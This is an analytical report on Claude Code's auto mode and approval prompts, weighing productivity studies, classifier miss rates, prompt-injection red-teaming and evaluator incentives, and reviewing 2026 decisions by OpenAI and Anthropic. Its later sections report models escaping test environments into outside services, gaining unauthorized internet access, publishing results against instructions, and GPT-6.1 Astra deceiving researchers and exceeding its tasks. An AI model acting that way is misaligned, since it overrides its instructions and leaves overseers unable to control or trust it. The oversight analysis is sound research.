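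Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic cites this as further evidence of a "deployment overhang", meaning that AI models can do more than people ask of them. However, better models could have caused both changes, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that such an overhang exists. All three companies sell AI models or products built on them.

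### Prompts that users approve or avoid

Anthropic's August 2026 post reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic concludes that many users approve commands reflexively, and its controlled test of dangerous commands supports that conclusion. The two percentages alone don't, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were sensible. Users may also reject a plan because it isn't what they want, which is rarely a reason to reject a command to run the tests.

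A 3% rejection rate is not negligible either. If each of the nine prompts in the sales-tax bug had a 3% chance of rejection, the programmer would reject at least one prompt while fixing about a quarter of such bugs. A buyer can't tell from the rate whether those rejections prevented damage or only redirected the agent.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence that they dislike them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. For 5% the rule covered any command, and for another 43% it covered a general programming tool such as Python, which can do nearly anything on the computer. Anthropic says the share is growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These users removed approvals while the developer's default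 still required them, so the developer's judgment can't have been the only influence.

The choice shows how much the person giving approvals values them, and that person may not be the buyer. A programmer who bypasses the checks saves their own time, while the employer bears most of the loss if the agent deletes a database. Gusto, a business software company, adopted auto mode partly because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

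The surveys and usage records may differ because some companies no longer require approval for each step an agent takes but still require it for the result. Managers tell VentureBeat that a person must approve changes to production, while their engineers let the agent run the commands leading up to those changes without asking for approval.

### A quarter more pull requests

If approvals waste time, programmers who drop them should produce more. Anthropic reports about 25% more pull requests from auto mode users, but these users chose the setting themselves, and the company doesn't say whether it compared them with colleagues or with their own earlier work.

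At the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), early adopters of AI tools were submitting nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other programmers before adopting them. Simply comparing adopters with everyone else would have attributed this existing difference to the tools. If auto mode attracted similar people, much of the 25% could also reflect differences that existed before they used it.

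The figure is also small beside one that Anthropic published the same day in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If waiting for approval had been the main limit on output, pull requests should have risen by much more than a quarter. Programmers evidently spend most of their time on other things, including deciding what to build and checking Claude's work.

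### One company's attempt to double its output

The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software and gave its programmers AI tools with no spending limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

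Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the earlier rate. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose only about 12% when a developer first adopted a tool, and most of the gain came with accumulated use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect at roughly 14% and 18%, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers argue that those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

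The extra pull requests were larger than the old ones, so developers were not meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The table shows how review changed, calculated from the shares that He and colleagues report and scaled to a starting total of 100 pull requests.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
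|---|---|---|
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers wrote comments on about two-thirds more pull requests, roughly matching the growth in the number of reviewers. Nearly all the remaining growth was in approvals without comments and pull requests that no human reviewed, which rose about ninefold. The share of pull requests that received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, and the company later let some through on automated approval.

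Quality did not fall on the available measures. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The company is also a favourable case, with many new projects and unlimited tools. In its older code, the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant.

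One company's monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Each additional pull request cost roughly $45 in tokens, although part of the spending replaced Cursor, which the company stopped using in February. If a programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, a pull request covers its token cost when it saves more than 45 minutes, not counting review time.

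The study measures the effect of adopting AI tools, so it can't show how much of the gain came from approving fewer of their actions. It does show that a buyer stopped having people review finished work once that review became too slow. No developer announcement prompted the change.

### Where the extra code goes

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked code from the first line to the released product. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they had adopted all three generations of tools, as a multiple of what it would have been without them. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a finished version ready for users.

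| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The first generation of tools completes code as a programmer types. The second makes changes that a programmer watches and approves, and the third takes a task away and returns finished work. Commits rose by 40% with the first generation, 140% with the first two and 180% with all three. Adding the unattended tools therefore raised commits by about 17% over what programmers achieved with supervised agents, from 2.4 to 2.8 times the level without any of the tools. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring what fewer approvals add. The gain is modest, similar to Anthropic's 25%, and it is in commits, which come well before release. Releases rose by only 30% with all three generations.

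Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort at the stage itself, such as review. How far the first can replace the second depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it were one or more, unlimited code would eventually make up for scarce reviewers. Their estimate is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for review. If the work arriving grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

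(θA⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ (theta) measures how heavily the stage depends on arriving work. If θ is one half, for example, doubling the arriving work raises output by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%. A buyer who has already doubled the amount of code awaiting review therefore gains very little from letting agents write even more, however few approvals they need.

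In practice, companies don't hold human effort fixed. They can hire reviewers or give them better tools, but the company in He's study mostly reduced human review. Removing approval prompts moves the queue to the pull request, which gives the buyer a reason to drop review there too. The buyer may not gain from the first change until it makes the second, and by then people see much less of the agent's work.

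Human review seems to be declining elsewhere too. In open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull requests, including those without detectable AI use. Open-source projects often have few reviewers and no paying customers, so these figures may not apply to companies.

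Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that the rising number of pull requests pushes developers to use AI for reviewing as well. Depending on the question, 39% to 46% of the developers surveyed used AI to draft review comments that a person then checked, and 13% to 23% let it comment autonomously. But 89% checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. Automated review therefore adds some checking work, though probably less than it saves.

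Human review may not be the only thing holding back releases. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications appearing in app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. If customers don't want more software, removing every approval would not help the company that makes it. The release counts are also limited because they leave out most software that companies build for themselves and give large and small releases equal weight.

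### Where step 1 holds

Anthropic chose the customers Vorwerck interviewed for it, and they are enthusiasts, but each still requires human approval for some actions. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding and once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and got three pull requests. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks the review before it goes out. At Gusto, Chad Kunsman checks every tool call by hand when the agent is working on production infrastructure. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

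These exceptions match the cost model's advice to set autonomy separately for each class of action. They also match the VentureBeat survey, in which companies were most reluctant at the point where a change reaches customers. Step 1 therefore holds best for work that a person can inspect and undo before it has any effect. For that work, users remove prompts without encouragement, and the measured gains in output also support the step, though they are modest and open to doubt. For irreversible actions, buyers say they want human approval, and even satisfied customers keep it.

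Outside software, the evidence is mostly opinion. Software made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Both studies of developer output also concern code, which is unusually easy to test. If a law firm or a hospital needs as long to check an agent's finished work as to approve its steps, as may be the case, it would gain little from dropping the approvals.

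None of these sources compares the time saved with the harm from the extra mistakes, so they don't show whether buyers gain overall. Anthropic could make this comparison because it changed the default for subscribers before Enterprise customers. It could apply He's method to its own records, comparing the same programmers before and after the change and using customers who had not yet moved as the control group. It would need to count both the pull requests that programmers shipped and the changes they later had to reverse.

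## What controlled tests show

Anthropic's published tests of auto mode address the narrower question of whether the automated check lets through more harmful actions than the people it replaces. Anthropic ran or arranged these tests and cited them when it made auto mode the default in its own product. The judgment that auto mode can be trusted therefore comes from a developer that earns money when its agents do more work.

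### From preview to default

Claude Code's auto mode puts a second AI model, the classifier, between the agent and the user's computer. Claude Code first checks each proposed tool call against any rules written by the user or the company, which can forbid an action or force a prompt. Routine file edits inside the project folder go ahead unchecked. The classifier reviews most of the rest and blocks whatever looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent can then look for a safer route or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to ordinary approval prompts.

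While the agent fixed the sales-tax bug, the programmer would probably see no prompts. The three file edits would skip the classifier, which would review up to six other actions. Anthropic says in its guide to permission modes that auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. The programmer therefore loses some chances to notice that the agent has misunderstood the job.

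The table shows how the setting spread during 2026. The June entry comes from Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) and the September entry from Anthropic's release notes (2026). Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* on 14 August that the change had taken effect.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Preview for Team plans |
| 1–5 June | Available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms |
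| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 28 September | Default for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan |
| Late October | Default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

When Anthropic launched the preview, it warned that the classifier might allow some risky actions and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake does little damage. Pik (2026), writing for the security company Backslash in April, cited a published miss rate of 17% for "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's August announcement left out the advice about isolation and recommended only that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A better check can justify milder advice, but the setting now also applies to people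 who never chose it.

Enterprise customers had about seven weeks after the August announcement before their default changed. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode. For the October change to the other Claude apps, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

In late September, Anthropic let some automated runs, which a script starts with no person present, begin in auto mode if nobody had chosen a setting. It reversed this in a later version of Claude Code, which starts those runs in Manual mode and refuses any action that needs approval unless the customer has arranged approval in advance.

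### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment on approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

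The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The table, calculated from Anthropic's totals, shows how the decisions overlap.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and only 5% of those that it missed. If they had reviewed the commands that auto mode let through, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A buyer whose staff read prompts this way gains almost nothing by keeping those staff as a backup.

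Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. At nine prompts per bug, a programmer in Manual mode would see the fiftieth prompt while fixing the sixth bug. Turan's simulated reviewer, described earlier, started out fully reliable and never fell below 20%, which is higher than the rate at which these testers started.

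Fatigue can't be the main reason the testers did badly, since they missed five out of six dangerous commands while still fresh. Part of the later decline may also come from differences in which testers got that far. A tester who approves everything without reading will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than one who reads each request, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the point at which the dangerous command appeared.

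The testers also had nothing at stake, because the project wasn't theirs and a bad approval could not have lost them a database or a customer. People guarding their own systems would probably do better, though it's hard to say how much. If real stakes tripled the testers' catch rate to about 41%, auto mode's rate would still be more than twice as high.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report what share of harmless commands the check blocked. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this experiment and been useless. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, so the check lets most work through. But neither the experiment nor the Gusto figure shows how many blocks were mistaken, which a buyer needs to know to work out how much time auto mode saves.

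### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from real projects, where people had something to lose. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

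At that severity or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The manual sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. In those sessions, someone had presumably approved the harmful action, which is some evidence against the objection that only testers with nothing at stake approve dangerous commands.

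But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and buyers need to know the risk across all sessions. If people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode and the safety system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones, 63 of those would contain serious harm at the 6.3% rate. Auto mode sessions may run longer and do more, so the system might flag 3,000 of them. At 2.4%, 72 would contain serious harm, more than under manual approval. Auto mode has the lower risk per session only if the system flags its sessions less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates.

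The users also differed. In May and June auto mode was optional, and Anthropic had recommended running it in isolated environments, so users who followed that advice had less for the agent to destroy. Anthropic could have removed this problem by offering auto mode to a random half of its subscribers for a few weeks before changing the default for everyone.

### Two outside evaluators

Anthropic also brought in two other organisations. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks and failures into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that the classifier had missed, along with recommendations. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

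On those unseen attacks, the improved check caught about half of what the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of what the earlier version had caught. Across the seen and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is the fairer measure because Anthropic had used the seen attacks to improve the check. If the check had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, it would now miss about 8%, so the improvement seems to have carried over to new cases. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies only to these deliberately malicious examples, not to ordinary use.

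Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot meant to develop a testing method, and it gives no miss rates. Apollo lists questions that it thinks developers of such checks still have to settle, including when a check should step in and what counts as a user authorising an action during a task that lasts for days. Apollo also builds a product for monitoring agents and invites other developers to commission similar tests, so it has an interest in pleasing future customers as well as in protecting its reputation.

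Anthropic commissioned the other evaluator, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times against each model, for 720 attempts per model. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | With the automated check | With no check |
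|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude figures provide very little evidence about auto mode. An average success rate of 0.09% over 2,160 attempts is about two successful attacks, so the check can have stopped only about two. Nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. The result for Anthropic's competitor is better evidence for automated checks, because a reviewer agent cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds.

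Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If 4% of all possible scenarios could beat the agent, a random sample of 72 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. Real attackers don't choose scenarios at random, since they keep looking until something works.

The comparison between companies also needs care. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on an older Claude model that was not tested, and it used its own browser connection without the safeguards that both companies build into theirs. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer the week before the results came out.

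### Tests that Anthropic did not commission

The four published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode vary widely. The least favourable result comes from an academic stress test of the version available in the spring. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers tested auto mode in 128 scenarios where it was unclear how far the user's permission extended. It failed to stop 81% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because many risky changes never reached the classifier.

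| Test | Cases | Missed by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, after fixes | Synthetic attacks and failures | 7% |
| Anthropic's tester study | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Early figure cited by Pik | Overeager actions | 17% |
| Stress test reported by Machine Heart | Actions with ambiguous permission | 81% |

Anthropic has changed the check since the spring, so the two lower figures may partly reflect improvement, but the kind of case tested probably explains more of the difference. The check does well on plainly dangerous commands and badly on cases that require judging what the user meant to allow. Apollo's open question about authorisation points to the same weakness. These unclear cases may be the more common problem for buyers, because an agent working alone overnight will meet many situations that its instructions didn't cover.

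*Ajar* (2026), a study of defences that limit what agents can do, supports part of Anthropic's case. In its scenario about updating a tenant's rent, auto mode allowed the correct action and blocked both of the wrong ones it had a chance to judge. But when the researchers put the instruction in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every action they presented. This is consistent with a check designed to stop an agent from exceeding its instructions. Such a check offers much less protection to a user who gives a careless instruction.

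Security researchers have also found ways past the check. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found weaknesses in every version it tested of an internal Anthropic monitor that, like auto mode, reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. In late August, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for one attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison later agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection.

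Outsiders have trouble repeating Anthropic's measurements. Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code, so *Ajar* could measure it only from inside Claude Code. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran the official program but replaced the classifier with an OpenAI model and used a third company's model as the agent. That setup tests Anthropic's rules and instructions, but customers use them with a different classifier, whose catch rate could be quite different.

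### Compared with what kind of review?

Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode was as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Many people do work that way, and there is good evidence that auto mode passes this test. But in the same announcement, Anthropic recommends auto mode for leaving an agent running for hours on large tasks. Without auto mode, few people would approve those tasks one command at a time. They would run fewer of them or break them into smaller pieces. Comparing auto mode with a distracted reviewer doesn't measure the risk of the extra work that auto mode makes practical.

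In the earlier example, one person could handle about seven times as many tasks without having to approve any of the agent's calls. In the tester study, a dangerous command got past auto mode about an eighth as often as it got past a person. Seven times as many tasks at an eighth of the risk would reduce harmful actions by only about a tenth. If output rises by only 25%, as Anthropic reports for auto mode users, harmful actions would fall by about 84%. Auto mode's effect on total harm therefore depends heavily on how much extra work people give their agents.

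Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode beats constant approval, because people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't stay careful. He still has doubts about the check, which missed 11% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's own study, and he described a kind of attack that he didn't think any version of it could stop. He wants independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He would also rather limit what an agent can reach, so that a wrong decision by the model, the check or the user does little harm. A seller could offer that protection and still let agents run unattended, since an agent that can't reach anything valuable hardly needs approvals.

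Mitchell and colleagues object to the comparison itself. They argue that today's prompts make good review nearly impossible, because users have to judge a fast stream of technical requests while doing their own work. They sum up this strain and the loss of skill described earlier as "oversight degrades the overseer". They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more a system automates, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. Auto mode has this problem by design, because it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, when the situation is likely to be unusual and the user may not have reviewed a command in weeks.

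They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later models on them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour confident-sounding agents over accurate ones. Auto mode could weaken this loop by removing tired users' clicks from the record, although the same problem could arise if developers trained agents to get past the classifier.

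The position paper suggests other remedies for poor review besides the pauses and rotation covered earlier. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all of it for review at once. Reviewers could write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's proposal. Employers could make sure reviewers don't personally benefit when an action goes through. The paper includes no new experiment, so nobody knows how well reviewers working this way would have done against the 1,053 commands.

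The table uses the cost equation from Darapaneni and colleagues, extended as before to reviewers who miss some mistakes, to show when a better reviewer would be worth having. A human review costs 1, the automated check costs 0.04 (one cent versus 25 cents), and β is 1.5. The middle column is for actions whose expected harm is half the cost of a review, and the right-hand column is for those whose expected harm is five times that cost. The 80% catch rate for a careful reviewer is an assumption.

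| Who reviews | Cost per action, low stakes | Cost per action, high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.25 | 12.50 |
| A person who catches 13.6% | 1.99 | 10.92 |
| A careful person who catches 80% | 1.13 | 2.30 |
| Auto mode, catching 89% | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Auto mode, catching 19% | 0.94 | 9.01 |

For low-stakes actions, the automated check is cheapest even at the poor catch rate from the ambiguous scenarios, because a person's time costs more than the harm it prevents. For high-stakes actions, the cheaper option depends on the catch rate. At 89%, the check is much cheaper than the careful reviewer, but at 19% the reviewer costs about a quarter as much as the check. A buyer therefore needs the miss rate for its own risky actions, not an average over many kinds of action.

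Anthropic responds to these doubts partly by arguing, in Vorwerck's words, that human oversight "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. It also points to plans, which users reject far more often than single commands. Claude Code can present a plan, wait for approval and then carry it out in auto mode, which is close to the grouped review that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. But Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and approving a plan doesn't protect anyone when the agent departs from it.

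The company's guide warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Customers can follow that advice by writing rules that force a prompt before, for example, any change to the live database, and these rules still apply in auto mode. Given the figures in the table, requiring these prompts is a sensible policy. Its weakness is that customers have to know which of their actions are dangerous and write the rules themselves.

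### Does it matter who pays the tester?

Anthropic chose the comparison, the dangerous commands and the evaluators. Nothing suggests that anyone falsified the results. Anthropic also published the 12% and 7% miss rates and how little auto mode added to protection against prompt injection, though it did not have to. Still, testers who depend on the company they test have produced badly misleading results elsewhere, and economists have measured how misleading they were in one industry.

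Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, India, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

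The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in factory smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The same auditors also reported more accurately under the new rules than under the old ones, so the rules mattered more than who the auditors were. The plants then reduced their pollution by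 an average of about 0.21 standard deviations.

Some of this applies to AI agents. An evaluator that hopes for repeat work from a developer has the same reason as Gujarat's auditors to avoid reporting bad news. The trial also found that honest reporting changed what the plants did, which suggests that better evaluation could make agents safer as well as more accurately described.

Anthropic's incentives differ greatly from those of Gujarat's plants, so it would be wrong to assume that auto mode's miss rates are understated by anything like as much as the plants' readings were. The plants needed a certificate, and the cheapest way to get one was a false reading. Most of the harm fell on people living nearby, who were not the plants' customers. Anthropic wanted Apollo to find weaknesses so that it could fix them, and customers who lose data because of a bad check can leave. Its incentives are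 closer to those of the plants when the harm falls on outsiders, such as people whose personal data an agent leaks.

The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because repeated measurements and bonuses for accuracy may have caused much of it. For AI agents, the repeated measurements may be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the product. A developer that expected this would have less to gain from choosing a lenient evaluator.

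Paying evaluators independently would not remove the bias that seems most likely in Anthropic's case, which is in the choice of standard. In Gujarat the law set the pollution limit, and the auditors misreported the readings. No law sets a standard for approving an AI agent's actions, so Anthropic could choose its own, and it chose the average user clicking through prompts. A fully independent evaluator applying that standard would probably have reached the same verdict. A regulator, an insurer or a group of large customers could set a stricter one, such as comparing the harm per completed task with the harm under a careful reviewer. The evaluators would then need access to the classifier and to session records that Anthropic now keeps to itself.

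## What past decisions by developers show

Anthropic ran the tests itself and decided whether the results were good enough to make auto mode the default, and no outside body had to agree. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made a series of such decisions, some giving their agents more freedom and others taking it away. These decisions are the most direct evidence on step 4, that income may influence how a developer judges its test results, because in several of them a favourable judgment would have brought in money sooner.

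Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends the safeguards each powerful model needs, and senior leadership, which is also responsible for the company's income, accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees the decision. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as hacking needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

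The procedure doesn't specify how much proof is enough. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had criticised a company post on safety. He argued that it tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He was criticising stated principles, and a company can be stricter or looser than its principles when it has a particular model to sell.

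### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the company's decision to allow limited, monitored internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it published results outside the company although its instructions were to share them only internally.

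OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at it. OpenAI monitors whole runs because each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to something the user would have refused. Approval prompts have the same problem, since a reviewer who carefully read all 120 calls of a long task one at a time could still miss where they were leading.

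OpenAI had modest evidence for restoring access. It replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, but it published no counts. It reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since access resumed.

Customers couldn't buy the model, so little revenue was at stake, but OpenAI still wanted fewer interruptions. It described its first monitor as deliberately conservative and said it had since tuned the monitor to interrupt less without weakening it. A company can find supervision a nuisance even when it earns nothing from an agent's freedom, so wanting fewer approvals isn't by itself a sign that commercial interest has biased its judgment.

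### The August pause and the release of GPT-6 Astra

In the same month, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

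OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges a gap in the company's earlier precautions. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered riskiest, internal use of its most advanced models and its largest training runs, and had not monitored every run that used tools. Its July account of a well-monitored model was therefore a poor guide to its monitoring elsewhere.

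OpenAI wrote that its precautions came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI took these precautions voluntarily, so it cared about more than speed. But the pause affected models it hoped to sell later, and Fortune's report suggests that work on customer-facing products continued.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI, Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the company's framework requires. A rule written before the commercial stakes were clear therefore constrained the company. But OpenAI can also change the rule,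 and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported eleven days later that it was doing so. The company described the rewrite as an extension to cover training as well as release.

GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. Sam Altman called it the company's "most aligned model ever" in an interview reported in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the model's technical document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Altman's claim can be true even if the model is unreliable,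 but a buyer deciding how many approvals to drop would have heard his claim much more easily than the caution.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September OpenAI discovered that a research model had gained limited, unauthorized internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and using them internally with tools. To test its repairs, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI has since trained these models without internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes the company calling this "the responsible approach".

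During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, but that the model deceived researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The New York Times gave a similar account (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said publicly that the model had not met the requirements for keeping to the task, getting authorisation and communicating with the user (UA.News, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*).

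This is the clearest case of a developer declining to sell an autonomous agent because it didn't trust the agent. The improved ability to work without people would have attracted buyers, but the model behaved badly when it worked that way.

The revenue OpenAI gave up is harder to establish. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been ready at the start of October, customers waited almost seven weeks for a better flagship. If it had been due at the end of October, they waited two and a half weeks. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale in the meantime, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol came out at about the time of the cancellation.

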